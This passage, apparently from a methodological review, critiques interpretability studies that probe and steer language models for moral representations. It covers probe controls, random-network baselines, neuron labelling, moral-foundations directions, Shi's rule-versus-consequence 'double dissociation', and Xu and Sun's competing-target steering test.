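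Xu and colleagues maintain that "uneven transfer" still accurately describes how the probes behave, and they are right. The paraphrase test was meant to determine whether the unevenness reflects five moral theories or five ways of writing a question, and the result favours the wording. Xu and colleagues also suggest that one model's trouble with commonsense items reflects its Chinese training, but the two Qwen models, which are also Chinese, showed a different pattern.

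### What a "deontology" probe predicts

Even with better controls, a probe trained on a deontology dataset predicts the labels in that dataset, which may have nothing to do with whether the model is reasoning from duty.

Suppose an item in such a dataset says that a neighbour asked Ana to water her plants, and Ana didn't, because it had rained all week. Most people would accept the excuse. A deontologist can say that the request did not cover watering soaked plants, and a consequentialist can say that nobody was worse off. A model could weigh outcomes in every case and still give the labels the dataset's makers expected. A very accurate "deontology" probe would then be detecting the results of consequentialist reasoning.

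The utilitarianism subset has a similar problem. A person can know that a pleasant event is preferable to an unpleasant one without being committed to maximising welfare, and Kant would have agreed that it is preferable. The labels in both subsets are the same whichever theory is correct, so they can't distinguish a model that follows one theory from a model that follows the other.

A more informative probe would need labels based on how the model's verdicts respond to changes in the rule and the outcomes. Creating these labels takes much more work than using an existing dataset, because the researcher has to test the model on several versions of each prompt. The same caution applies to the probes that Shi trained to separate rule framing from consequence framing.

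### Controls for probes

The simplest control is to test the probe on new wording. Researchers usually train a probe on a random part of a dataset and test it on the rest, but the two parts share templates and recurring words. It is better to hold out whole phrasings, so that the test sentences differ in kind from the training sentences. A researcher should also swap which letter stands for which answer. In the heater case, she could write one set of prompts in which a lie would break a company rule that nobody mentions, and another set that discusses company rules although the letter to be written would be truthful. If the probe's output rises with talk of rules across both sets, the probe is tracking framing.

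In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another check, the control task, which trains the same kind of probe to predict a nonsense label. For example, a researcher might assign each verb at random to group 1 or group 2 and label each scenario with its main verb's group. If the probe predicts this label on new scenarios nearly as well as it predicts the moral one, its success with the moral label may also come from memorised words. Memorisation is a risk because activations have so many dimensions. With 4,096 activations per text, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling of 4,000 texts perfectly, so accuracy on the training texts is uninformative. Xu and colleagues decided against control tasks and relied on uneven transfer, replication across models and the link to unstable answers.

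Researchers also need to correct for the number of tests they run. In 2009 Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. They found voxels in the fish that predicted the emotional content, using a standard analysis that tested every voxel separately without correcting for the number of tests. With a threshold of 0.05, one test in twenty will be significant by chance. If someone tries a probe on 32 layers of a model that contains no relevant information, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.0016 in this case.

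Méloux and colleagues named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after this experiment. The random network in their film-review test was an untrained copy of BERT, an older language model. They found that several of the main patterns in its activations correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive, though they expect that none would remain significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

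Correction doesn't help when a result is large but comes from the wrong source. Their comparison with random copies addresses that problem, and as a formal test it has three steps:

1. Train a probe on the real network and record its accuracy.
2. Give the network new random weights, train a new probe on it, and repeat this B times.
3. Count the random copies on which the probe does at least as well as on the real network. If there are k of them, the p-value is (1 + k)/(B + 1).

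With 100 random copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or just under 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05.

Méloux and colleagues ran this test for sentiment on 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers did significantly better. They also tested a small model, Pythia-160m, on the latitude and longitude of places. They randomised its layers but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. This fell to 38% after the random layers, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones.

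A probe can find sentiment even in a random network, which has learned nothing. Such a network still gives each word its own pattern of numbers, and the average over a sentence keeps some trace of which words were in it. The probe can then learn from its own training labels that the pattern for "awful" goes with bad reviews. The sentiment information comes from the text, and the probe learns to identify it.

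Sorting pleasant from unpleasant scenarios is close to sentiment analysis, and sorting passages about promises from passages about casualties may require little more than detecting particular words. If a probe for rules works equally well on a copy of the model with random weights, the trained model may still contain information about rules. Much better performance on the trained model is evidence that training contributed something, although several incompatible accounts of what it contributed may still fit.

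### Labels from the most active examples

Researchers train a probe by choosing a label and finding a direction that matches it, whereas automatic description starts from a neuron or feature and finds words that fit it. Transluce, an interpretability platform, collects the passages on which a neuron is most active and has a language model propose descriptions of what they share. A second model, the simulator, predicts the neuron's activations from each description, and the system keeps the description that gives the best predictions.

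Suppose that a neuron's 20 most activating passages, out of a million, all concern moral dilemmas. These passages show what accompanies the neuron's most extreme activity, but calculating a Bayes factor requires the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and they provide neither. The neuron may be inactive during most dilemmas, and it may be moderately active on 50,000 passages about card games that didn't make the top 20.

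The simulator's score helps a little, since a description that predicts activity in the wrong places will score lower than a better one. But the highest-scoring candidate might still predict poorly. A single score also can't show how often the neuron is active on the texts that matter for an inference, such as polite refusals that cite company policy. Labels can look sensible even when there is nothing to describe. Méloux and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues in which sparse autoencoders found apparently interpretable features in language models with random weights.

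### Neurons with ethical descriptions

In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Ali Dasdan and colleagues used Transluce's descriptions to study moral prompts. They wrote or collected 54 prompts. Seventeen were classic dilemmas, policy questions and questions about ethics itself, and six were role-playing scenarios. The other 31 were trolley problems that varied either the mechanism, such as a lever or a software command, or the identity of the people on the tracks.

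For each prompt, Transluce produced a ranked list, usually of 21,000 to 50,000 neurons. Transluce ranked the neurons by comparing each one's activation with a level that neuron reaches only about once in 100,000 tokens, so a high rank means that the activation was unusually high for that neuron. Dasdan and colleagues counted a neuron as ethics-labelled if its description contained a word from a list that included "moral", "duty", "harm", "consequence" and "safety". They removed 88 neurons whose descriptions used such words in an unrelated sense.

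About 5% of the listed neurons were ethics-labelled. Their share hardly varied between the groups of prompts, but their ranks varied more. The first ethics-labelled neuron was typically third on the list for a trolley prompt and ninth for the other prompts. Ethics labels were also about four times as common in the top ten of the trolley lists as in the lists overall.

Much of this result depends on a single neuron. Its description mentions "ethical dilemmas, utilitarianism, and action choices related to saving people", and it was in the top ten for all 31 trolley prompts. When the researchers changed only this neuron's label, the median rank of the first ethics-labelled neuron fell from third to sixth or seventh, and the concentration in the top ten dropped from fourfold to about twofold. Trolley problems are a standard topic in writing about ethics, so a neuron that responds to such writing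 could produce this result without contributing to the verdict.

Other neurons seem to respond to the prompt's wording. One that responds to phrases about pulling levers was among the five most active neurons without an ethics label in 7 of the 16 prompts that varied people's identity, all of which involve a lever, but in only 1 of the 15 that varied the mechanism. Moral vocabulary in the prompt didn't reliably make ethics-labelled neurons the most active. When the researchers asked the model to rank five moral values, the most active ethics-labelled neuron ranked only 78th. They suggest that concrete harm to identifiable people matters more than moral words for activating these neurons, though they note exceptions in both directions.

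The data also combine the prompt with the model's reply, so a neuron could rank high because the model wrote the word "utilitarian" in its answer, after reaching a verdict or while justifying one. The neuron lists also cannot explain the verdicts, because the researchers took the verdicts from a separate run. In that run, the model recommended intervening in 19 trolley cases, recommended against it in one and gave no definite recommendation in 11.

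The 5% figure doesn't show that ethics plays a small part in the model's answers. Dasdan and colleagues collected no non-moral prompts, so 5% might be unusually high, unusually low or about the same as for a prompt about a recipe. The share also counts neurons without measuring their effects. Suppose, to simplify, that 100 equally active neurons push a verdict in the same direction. If 5 ethics-labelled neurons each have a weight of 10 and the other 95 each have a weight of 0.1, the 5 contribute 50 and the rest contribute 9.5. With the weights reversed, the 5 would contribute almost nothing, however high they ranked.

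The labels may also miss neurons that contribute to moral judgments. A utilitarian verdict in a trolley case depends on comparing five deaths with one, so neurons described as tracking numbers could be essential to it. Similarly, a good judgment about a medical dilemma requires medical information. As Dasdan and colleagues put it, ethical vocabulary in a description is neither necessary nor sufficient for a neuron to carry ethically relevant information. They recommend interventions to find out which neurons matter.

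Even a perfect version of their count would not separate deontological from consequentialist reasoning, because the word list includes both "duty" and "consequence", as well as the names of both theories. BrainMap similarly puts all reasoning into one category.

### The moral-foundations study

Yu, Yi and colleagues offer a stronger case in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026), because they tested their labels against human judgments and by steering. They used moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral concerns fall into several partly separate kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They studied seven base models and a version of each that was further trained to follow instructions.

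They began with about 200 one-sentence scenarios for each foundation, most of them written by a language model and reviewed by experts. They wrote another set about breaches of social convention, which are odd or rude but not immoral. For each foundation, they subtracted the average activations for the convention scenarios from the average for that foundation's scenarios. Both sets describe someone's questionable behaviour in the same format and at a similar length, so the comparison removes some of the differences that confounded Greene's personal and impersonal dilemmas.

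Next they tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation and that had not been used to construct the directions. This is a demanding version of the held-out wording test, because real posts are very different from one-sentence scenarios. All five directions separated the labelled posts from comparison posts in all seven base models, but only modestly. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen labelled post scores higher than a randomly chosen comparison post, so chance is 0.5. The median AUC across base models ranged from 0.56 for loyalty to 0.61 for authority.

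These numbers are far below the accuracies of over 90% that probes can reach on their own datasets. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.61 would mean that a threshold halfway between the averages flagged about 58% of the authority posts and 42% of the others. The Bayes factor would be about 1.4, weaker than the evidence from Broca's area for language. Even that may be slightly too high, because the researchers used the layer at which each direction best separated the posts.

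Some foundations were also hard to tell apart. In the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B, the separation between loyalty posts and authority posts was only 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 0.82 between sanctity and authority. A high score on this model's loyalty direction would therefore be weak evidence that a text involved loyalty rather than authority.

Yu and colleagues labelled the sparse-autoencoder features most closely aligned with each direction. For each feature, they found which of 50,000 web documents activated it most and asked GPT-5.1 to describe what the feature responded to. They told it to describe the feature neutrally first and to assign a foundation only if the evidence was strong. Five people who knew the theory then checked the interpretations. This produced finer distinctions, such as separate features for physical suffering and emotional distress.

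The human check makes a description more likely to fit the examples, but it doesn't test how the feature responds to other inputs, so selectivity is still unmeasured. Several "authority" features respond to mentions of governments and national leaders or to the founding of institutions. These are topics, and someone can write about a government without believing that anyone should obey it.

Unlike the directions that Xu and colleagues found, those that Yu and colleagues found affect answers to moral questions. Yu and colleagues steered each model by adding each direction to its activations at seven strengths, from −20% to +20% of the activations' usual size, and had the model rate statements from a moral questionnaire on a scale from 1 to 5. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, they found a layer at which the ratings for that foundation rose and fell almost linearly with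 the strength of steering. Adding the ten selected features together usually had a larger effect. In the 11 models they checked, steering with the main directions changed scores on a standard test of general knowledge by at most 2.25 percentage points.

It is less clear how specific the effect is. The main result covers only the questionnaire items for the foundation being steered, so a direction that made the model agree more with every statement would also produce it. Yu and colleagues ran one test that controls for this. They steered from authority towards care and measured the model's values on a different questionnaire, subtracting its average rating to cancel out general agreement. The values moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases (76%). Every prediction, including one about political views, held in four of the models, and none held in one base model.

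The study therefore supports the claim that many of these models represent distinctions related to moral foundations, and that changing the corresponding activations changes how they rate moral statements. It doesn't test verdicts in cases where duties and outcomes conflict, and the foundations don't correspond to the two theories. One person may refuse to push the stranger off the footbridge because it is wrong to harm him, and another may push because five people would otherwise die. Both are concerned about harm, so a care direction could be active in a model that reasoned either way, and strengthening it could make the model either more or less likely to endorse pushing.

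## A reported double dissociation between rule and consequence framing

The directions that Yu and colleagues found came from texts about care, loyalty and other moral concerns. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) looked for something closer to the difference between the two moral theories, using questions that ask for a judgment by a rule or by outcomes. Shi reports two directions in a model's activations. One tracks whether a question is framed around a rule or outcomes, and the other tracks whether the correct answer is "acceptable".

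Shi calls this a double dissociation, but it separates the framing of a question from its answer. Rule framing and consequence framing are opposite ends of the same direction, so the result doesn't show that one part of the model handles rules and another handles outcomes.

### Two framings and two labels

Shi used templates to turn scenarios from ETHICS and two other collections of everyday moral situations, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101, into questions. One rule-framed question is whether being careful around unfamiliar animals is acceptable, given the social rule that you should be careful around them. One consequence-framed question is whether it is acceptable for an accountant to take money from his company and hide the loss, considering the likely effects on those involved. A model could answer the first question just by detecting that the rule repeats the description of the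 act.

The correct answers came from the source datasets. Shi balanced the 720 training questions so that each combination of framing (rule or consequence) and label ("acceptable" or "unacceptable") occurred 180 times. Shi used another 240 questions to choose a layer and 240 more to test the probes, and also wrote 32 questions in new wording.

The three models were instruction-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. At each layer, Shi recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, rescaled them so that each had the same spread across questions, and trained one probe to predict the framing and another to predict the label. Dividing a probe's weights by the original spreads converts them to a direction in the model's activation space. Shi then chose the layer where the two groups of questions were furthest apart relative to the variation within each group.

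| Model | Layer | Framing direction and framing | Framing direction and label | Label direction and label | Between the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10 of 28 | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
| Llama | 11 of 32 | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral | 15 of 32 | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

Each direction correlates strongly with the property its probe learned to predict and hardly at all with the other.

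### How balanced labels produce this pattern

Shi computed these correlations on the same 720 questions used to train the probes. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* describes such circular analysis, or double dipping, as a common error in neuroscience. The error matters here because the balanced design can produce the whole pattern by itself.

Let s be 1 for a rule-framed question and −1 for a consequence-framed one, and let p be 1 for "acceptable" and −1 for "unacceptable". Each combination occurs 180 times, so s and p have a correlation of zero. If both probes fit their training data perfectly, one outputs s and the other outputs p. Whatever the activations represent, the first output will then have a correlation of 1 with framing and 0 with the label, the second will have the reverse, and the two outputs will be uncorrelated.

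Shi's probes did not output s and p exactly, but a weaker version of the argument still applies. With balanced labels, the squares of an output's correlations with s and p cannot add up to more than 1. Mistral's correlation of 0.978 with framing therefore limits its correlation with the label to 0.21. The limit for Qwen is 0.44, so the arithmetic alone doesn't explain a correlation as low as 0.025. But training pushes the correlation lower, because any variation with the label is noise for a probe trained to predict framing.

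Shi's probes also had enough activations to memorise meaningless labels. According to Cover's theorem, as presented in *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019), a linear classifier can separate up to about two randomly labelled points per dimension. Qwen has 3,584 activations per layer, so the limit is about 7,000 questions, ten times as many as Shi used for training. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), a probe trained on shuffled labels separated its training items perfectly but had an AUC of 0.492 on new ones. If Shi had given every question two meaningless labels, balanced in the same way, the training data would probably have shown a "double dissociation" between them too.

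The probes did learn more than this, since both scored 1.000 on the 240 unseen test questions. That is unsurprising for framing, because a classifier that only counted words also scored 1.000. The label probe's perfect score is harder to explain, because Qwen gave the labelled answer to only 61.3% of the benchmark questions. A model can contain information that it doesn't use in its answers, but perfect accuracy on moral labels suggests that the probe used a simpler cue. For instance, Shi describes pairing each scenario with both framings. If one version was in the training set and the other in the test set, the probe could have recognised the scenario. Shi reports word-counting baselines only for framing, so we can't tell whether word counts would also predict the labels.

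Shi also describes the two directions as orthogonal (at right angles) because their outputs have a low correlation. But these are different properties, since orthogonal directions can have correlated outputs if the activations themselves vary together. Different directions also don't necessarily have different functions. *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* found that, in 13 models, different moral systems had distinguishable directions that could still substitute for one another in their effects.

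### Questions in new wording

The 32 hand-written questions are a stricter test of the framing probe because they share no phrasing with the training data. Shi compared the probe with two classifiers that count words or pairs of words and with a detector that looks for framing words from a hand-picked list.

| Method | Benchmark questions | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Framing probe | 1.000 | 0.594 |
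| Single words | 1.000 | 0.500 |
| Word pairs | 1.000 | 0.438 |
| Hand-picked keywords | 0.879 | 0.750 |

The probe classified 19 of the 32 new questions correctly. Random guessing would do at least as well about 19% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the probe generalises at all. Shi reports that the probe beat the stronger word-counting classifier by 0.156 in accuracy, but the gap was actually 0.094, or three questions. The 0.156 figure is the gap to the weaker classifier. The keyword detector got 24 questions right, which random guessing would match or beat less than 1% of the time.

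Shi points out that a question has to indicate its framing somehow, so some keywords will survive any rewriting. This is a reasonable defence of the test, and half of the new questions were about legal matters, which may have made them harder for the probe. Still, a list of words identified the framing better than this probe did from the model's activations.

Shi also tested the probe on each source after training it on the others. Accuracy was 1.000 on Social Chemistry 101 and on the commonsense part of ETHICS, 0.900 on Moral Stories, and 0.517 on the deontology part of ETHICS. The average is 0.854, but Shi emphasises the average without the deontology part, which is 0.967.

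The probe transferred to sources with similar question templates and failed on the deontology questions, which use a different template. In both framings, these questions begin "Given that" and continue with an excuse. The rule version then asks whether the excuse justifies setting aside the moral rule, and the consequence version asks, "do the circumstances make this action acceptable despite the general prohibition?" The consequence version doesn't mention outcomes, so even a perfect detector of talk about outcomes would have had trouble recognizing it.

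Shi argues that the direction is present in the deontology questions anyway, because the direction learned without them has a cosine similarity of 0.835 with the one learned from all four sources (1 would mean the directions are identical). But the two probes shared most of their training data, so their directions should be similar whether or not the deontology questions contain the direction.

Shi also acknowledges that framing was balanced across the whole dataset but not within each source, so the source partly predicted the framing. The probe could have gained accuracy from a source's style, such as the first-person sentences in ETHICS. Using every scenario in both framings, as the paper's description of the design suggests, would have prevented this.

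### Steering towards "acceptable"

To test whether the framing direction affects answers, Shi added it to the activations at the last token of the prompt. In the main experiment on Qwen, the strength was 60 or −60, about 14% of the usual size of the activations at layer 10. Shi measured the answer as the log of the total probability of "acceptable" and "yes" minus the log of the total probability of "unacceptable" and "no". A rise of 2 in this measure multiplies the odds of approval by about 7.

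| Framing | Label | Strength | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Acceptable | +60 | +2.03 |
| Rule | Unacceptable | +60 | +2.88 |
| Consequence | Acceptable | −60 | −0.64 |
| Consequence | Unacceptable | −60 | −1.38 |

Shi steered the rule-framed questions in one direction and the consequence-framed questions in the other, so steering seems at first to affect the two framings in opposite ways. In the discussion, however, Shi reports that +60 makes approval more likely for all four kinds of question. The simplest description of the result is therefore a general push towards "acceptable".

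A push towards approval would also explain why Qwen's accuracy rose from 61.3% to 65.0%. Qwen approved too rarely, giving "acceptable" a probability below 0.1 on 59% of the benchmark questions. The largest gain, from 18.3% to 31.7%, was on consequence-framed questions labelled "acceptable", where any push towards approval would help.

The framing direction had this effect even though it is almost uncorrelated with the label. On rule-framed questions labelled "acceptable", its effect was larger than that of the label direction, which raised approval by only 1.11. The explanation may be that the labels are the datasets' answers, and Qwen's answers often differed from them. A direction could therefore closely track Qwen's tendency to approve without correlating with the labels. Shi could test this by correlating the direction with the model's answers.

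Other researchers have found general approval directions in these models. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, had eight models, including all three of Shi's, support or oppose statements about values. They then found the direction along which each model's activations varied most. Steering along it changed both how much the models supported the statements and whether they classified news headlines as positive or negative. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, built a direction from non-moral norms, such as those of prudence and etiquette. In all 14 of their models, including Shi's Qwen and Llama, adding it raised the models' evaluations of moral conduct, non-moral conduct, and things such as a harvest. If Shi's framing direction overlaps even slightly with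 a direction like these, steering along it will change verdicts for reasons unrelated to rules.

Shi's controls don't rule out the possibility that the framing direction is a general approval direction. At a strength of 40, the framing direction moved answers by 1.72 on average, while two random directions moved them by 0.78 and 0.64. A general approval direction would also be expected to move answers more than a random one. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, note that Shi did not use a competing framing as a control.

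Shi also argues that framing and label can't lie on a single axis of strictness, because on questions labelled "acceptable", the framing direction raised approval by 2.24 and the label direction lowered it by 1.11. But the framing direction was applied at a strength of +60 and the label direction at −60. If both directions pointed roughly towards approval, adding one and subtracting the other would also have opposite effects.

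Some of the steering results are also inconsistent. Shi repeated the experiment at layers 6 to 15 with a strength of +60. Approval rose in some cases and fell in others, but at every layer the shift was more positive for consequence-framed questions than for rule-framed ones. This is the paper's best evidence that the effect depends on framing. At layer 10, however, the shift for rule-framed questions labelled "acceptable" was −1.08 in this experiment and +2.03 in the main one, apparently under the same conditions. The difference is about 12 times the standard error of the main result.

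Shi reports contradictory sizes for the framing effect. In the layer experiment, the two framings differ by 2.00 at layer 10 on questions labelled "acceptable". In the main results, the average shift for these questions is 2.24 and the rule-framed half shifts by 2.03. The consequence-framed half must therefore shift by about 2.46, so the framings differ by only about 0.43. Shi is also inconsistent about which way the direction points. He describes +60 as a push towards consequence framing, but elsewhere explains its effect by an association between rule framing and approval.

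### The ten conflict pairs

Shi's main argument against a general push comes from 20 of the newly worded questions, which form ten conflict pairs. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare medication. A 10-year-old and a 70-year-old both need it, and the 70-year-old was on the waiting list first. Both questions ask whether the doctor may give the dose to the older patient. The rule-framed version states that the first-come-first-served rule must be followed, and is labeled "acceptable". The consequence-framed version states that treating the child would save about 60 more years of life, and is labeled "unacceptable".

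Before steering, Qwen answered four of the ten rule-framed questions correctly. Steering at a strength of +60 flipped three answers from wrong to right, bringing the total to seven. On the ten consequence-framed questions, steering moved Qwen's answers towards approval by an average of 2.61 but flipped none of them, so eight were correct both before and after. Shi concludes that a general push towards "acceptable" cannot explain the difference, because it would have flipped answers in both groups.

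A general push changes an answer only if the model was already close enough to changing it. Suppose that all ten pairs have their labels the same way round as the medication pair. Then Qwen answered "unacceptable" to the six rule-framed questions it got wrong and the eight consequence-framed questions it got right. Suppose its log-odds of approval on the six rule-framed questions were −0.5, −1, −2, −4, −4 and −5. Adding 2.6 to each makes the first three positive, so Qwen now answers those correctly and its rule-framed score rises from four to seven. If its log-odds on the eight consequence-framed questions were all below −3, adding 2.6 changes none of those answers. Qwen already approved in the other two consequence-framed questions, so a push towards approval doesn't change those answers either.

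Applying the same push to every question would therefore produce exactly these results. Shi offers almost the same explanation, that the lack of changes is consistent with a ceiling effect in which the model was too confident in its correct answers for steering to reverse them. If so, the conflict pairs can't rule out a general push.

The numbers are also very small. If three of the 20 questions changed at random, all three would be rule-framed about 11% of the time. Shi acknowledges that ten questions per group leave wide margins of error and treats the result as consistent with the proposed mechanism rather than as proof of it.

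Pairs with the labels reversed would be a better test. For the heater letter, the rule-framed question could state that the company forbids reporting tests that nobody ran, making the correct answer "unacceptable". The consequence-framed question could state that the heater is safe and that the letter will keep a family from spending the winter without heat, making the correct answer "acceptable". A direction that pushed the model towards approval in general would worsen its answers to the rule-framed questions in these pairs. A direction that made the model more responsive to rules would improve its answers both to those questions and to rule-framed questions like the one about the medication.

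### Ablation and order effects

Shi ablated the framing direction and the label direction at layer 10, the paper's nearest equivalent to a neuropsychologist's two lesions, but this had almost no selective effect. The paper therefore reports a double dissociation in correlations, but not in impairments.

Shi suggests that the model stores the same information in several places, so removing one copy makes little difference. This is plausible, particularly because later layers can reread the words of the question in the prompt. But removal would also make little difference if the model's answers didn't normally depend on these directions. Steering can't distinguish between the two explanations, since a model may respond to steering along a direction it otherwise uses little. A researcher could instead keep removing directions, at every layer and token, until no probe could recover the framing,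 then check whether the model still answered the two kinds of question differently.

Shi offers further evidence that the directions are independent. Shi steered with both, in either order, and measured how much the order mattered. The average difference was 0.719, compared with 0.915 for pairs of random directions. Shi reports p < 0.0001 for this comparison, but also places the result at the 8th percentile of 100 random pairs. This means about eight of those pairs showed an equal or smaller difference, which corresponds to a p-value of roughly 0.08.

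### Which of the four claims the results support

The study doesn't test whether the models' verdicts match a moral theory (Claim 1). The labels come from datasets that define what is acceptable by ordinary moral opinion. In the conflict pairs, an answer counts as correct if it follows from the rule or outcome stated in the question, so a model can get both halves of a pair right by following each question's framing.

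The results do support a narrow version of Claim 2, that the models register the framing of a question. On questions built from familiar templates, the framing can be identified perfectly from the activations. The result on new questions makes it doubtful that the models register anything more general than the templates' wording.

The evidence for Claim 3, that the models use this information, is incomplete. Shi rewrote 60 consequence-framed questions as rule-framed ones and found that the answers moved by about as much as they did under steering along the framing direction. But the rewritten questions also supplied a rule that the originals lacked, and the similar effect sizes don't show that rewriting works through the framing direction. Steering with the label direction also had an effect of similar size, and the ablation gave no sign that the models depend on the framing direction.

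Nothing in the study supports Claim 4, which concerns how the model computes its verdict. The most relevant test found a correlation of −0.056 between the framing direction and the style of reasoning that a model used when the prompt favoured neither rules nor outcomes. The p-value of 0.79 implies a sample of only about 25 prompts, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.44 to 0.35. The test therefore provides no evidence of a relationship, but it can't exclude a moderate one.

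Shi doesn't make Claim 4. In a footnote, Shi explains that the paper doesn't use the terms "deontological" and "utilitarian" because the questions don't test the commitments of those theories. A model that separates the two framings, Shi writes, "has distinguished two ways of being asked, not adopted a moral theory." Shi also claims only sensitivity to framing because the keyword detector scored better and there was no correlation with spontaneous reasoning, and accepts that the ablation doesn't prove the directions are necessary. Shi is less careful in the paper's subtitle, "Dissociable Internal Representations of Moral Reasoning in LLMs".

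## Steering tested against a competing moral theory

Shi compared the framing direction with random directions, the usual control for steering. If a direction changes a model's answers more than a random one of equal length does, the size of the disturbance alone can't explain the effect. But this comparison doesn't show what the direction is selective for.

In the heater case, the researcher might build a "deontology" direction by taking the model's average activations under an instruction to reason as a Kantian and subtracting its average activations under a plain request for a decision. Suppose adding this direction makes the model appeal to duties more often, and adding a random direction doesn't. The Kantian instruction both asks for an ethical theory and specifies which one, so the direction mixes two differences from the plain request, much as Greene's personal dilemmas mixed several.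 If the effect comes entirely from asking for a theory, a direction built from a utilitarian instruction would make the model appeal to duties just as often. Comparison with a random direction can't test this, because a random direction isn't built from a request for any theory.

More elaborate controls can leave the same gap. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) compares steering directions with three controls: random directions of equal length, directions built from the same examples with shuffled labels, and directions that disrupt the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the steering directions do. The steering directions shifted the intended behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the shifts from all three controls were near zero. These are good controls for general disruption, but none of them is a direction for a neighbouring behaviour.

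*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) shows what such a control can reveal in a non-moral task. In a Qwen model, the direction for the target task had a normalised effect of 0.544, compared with 0.175 for a random direction, but three other structured directions had larger effects, between 0.612 and 0.665. In a Llama model, the target direction had an effect of 0.824 and no comparison direction exceeded 0.085. Only the Llama result suggests that the direction is selective for its task.

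### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun turned this kind of comparison into a formal test for moral theories. (Weilun Xu also led the study of probes trained on ETHICS.) They compared Kantian deontology with act utilitarianism, which judges each act by the welfare it produces, using moral situations from two public collections, MoReBench and MoralChoice.

The researchers first built matched steering vectors for the two moral theories, using the same method and the same 64 situations for each. For every situation, they recorded the model's activations at layer 20 of 32 under two instructions. One was neutral and asked for a decision and brief reasons, while the other named and defined the theory. The average difference between the two sets of activations was that theory's vector. Two other methods produced almost the same directions.

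Next, they added each vector while the model responded to new situations, and had another language model, Qwen3.5-27B, score every response for both theories. For each theory, the evaluator gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for the moral standard used, how it was applied to the situation, and how well it supported the conclusion. Dividing the total by six gives a score Y between 0 and 1. In designed checks, a response that only named a theory received no credit for applying it.

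The test then compares the two vectors on the same score. If v_K is the Kantian vector and v_U the utilitarian one, their specificities are

S(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

S(U) = Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K),

and the final result is the average, [S(K) + S(U)]/2. These invented scores show how a vector can beat a random control and still fail:

| | Kantian score | Utilitarian score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.50 |
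| Random vector | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Kantian vector | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Utilitarian vector | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.21 more than the random vector does. But the utilitarian vector raises it almost as much, so S(K) is only 0.01. S(U) and the average are also 0.01.

Averaging S(K) and S(U) matters because one vector may simply be stronger. Suppose the Kantian vector raises both scores by 0.30 and the utilitarian vector raises both by 0.10. S(K) alone would look impressive at 0.20, but S(U) is −0.20, so the average is zero. They cancel exactly only if both scores respond equally to a general push. If the utilitarian score responded half as strongly, S(U) would be −0.10 and the average would be 0.05, even though neither vector favoured its own theory.

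A small average could still be a real effect that the experiment was too imprecise to detect. Xu and Sun therefore used an equivalence test, which requires researchers to say in advance how large an effect must be to matter. They set this margin at 1/12 (about 0.083), which is half a point on the six-point rubric. They classified a pair of vectors as below the margin only if the upper 95% confidence bound on its specificity was under 1/12 and a second statistical test agreed. If the interval was too wide to decide, they called the result undetermined.

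They also needed to check that their scores could distinguish the two theories, so as a positive control they asked the models directly for Kantian or utilitarian reasoning. If the scores had not differed under these instructions, similar scores under steering would have meant very little.

### Results in three models

Prompting separated the theories clearly in Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B. The vectors did not. Xu and Sun tested several kinds and strengths of vector on eight situations, all of which fell below the margin, and then repeated the main configuration on 24 more. The results for all 32 situations, on the same scale for prompting and steering, were:

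| | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity of prompts that name a theory | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Specificity of steering vectors | 0.021 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Upper bound for steering vectors | 0.035 | 0.028 | 0.012 |
| Matched pairs with identical answers | 5% | 8% | 33% |

The last row doesn't depend on an evaluator, because any consistent scoring method must give a specificity of zero for a prompt where the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produce the same answer word for word. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all the identical answers in the first eight situations differed from the unsteered answer, so the two vectors had changed the model's response in the same way. In Qwen, most of these identical answers matched the unsteered answer.

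In one situation, a teacher can respond to a student suspected of cheating either by talking to the student and following school policy or by falsifying evidence. Without steering, OLMo chose the first option and scored 0.83 for both theories, since its explanation mentioned both due process and possible harm. An instruction to reason as a Kantian moved the Kantian score to 1.00 and the other to 0.00. With either steering vector, OLMo gave nearly the same explanation as it did without steering, and both scores stayed at 0.83.

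This example also shows a weakness in the main experiment. Two vectors that barely change the scores will easily pass as equivalent, and the strongest dose was only a sixth to a half as long as the average difference between neutral and prompted activations. The total change in the two scores was less than 1/12 in 14 of the 15 conditions where Xu and Sun calculated it. Three configurations each raised their own theory's score by about 0.09 or 0.10 on the four development situations, but all three lowered it on the first eight test situations.

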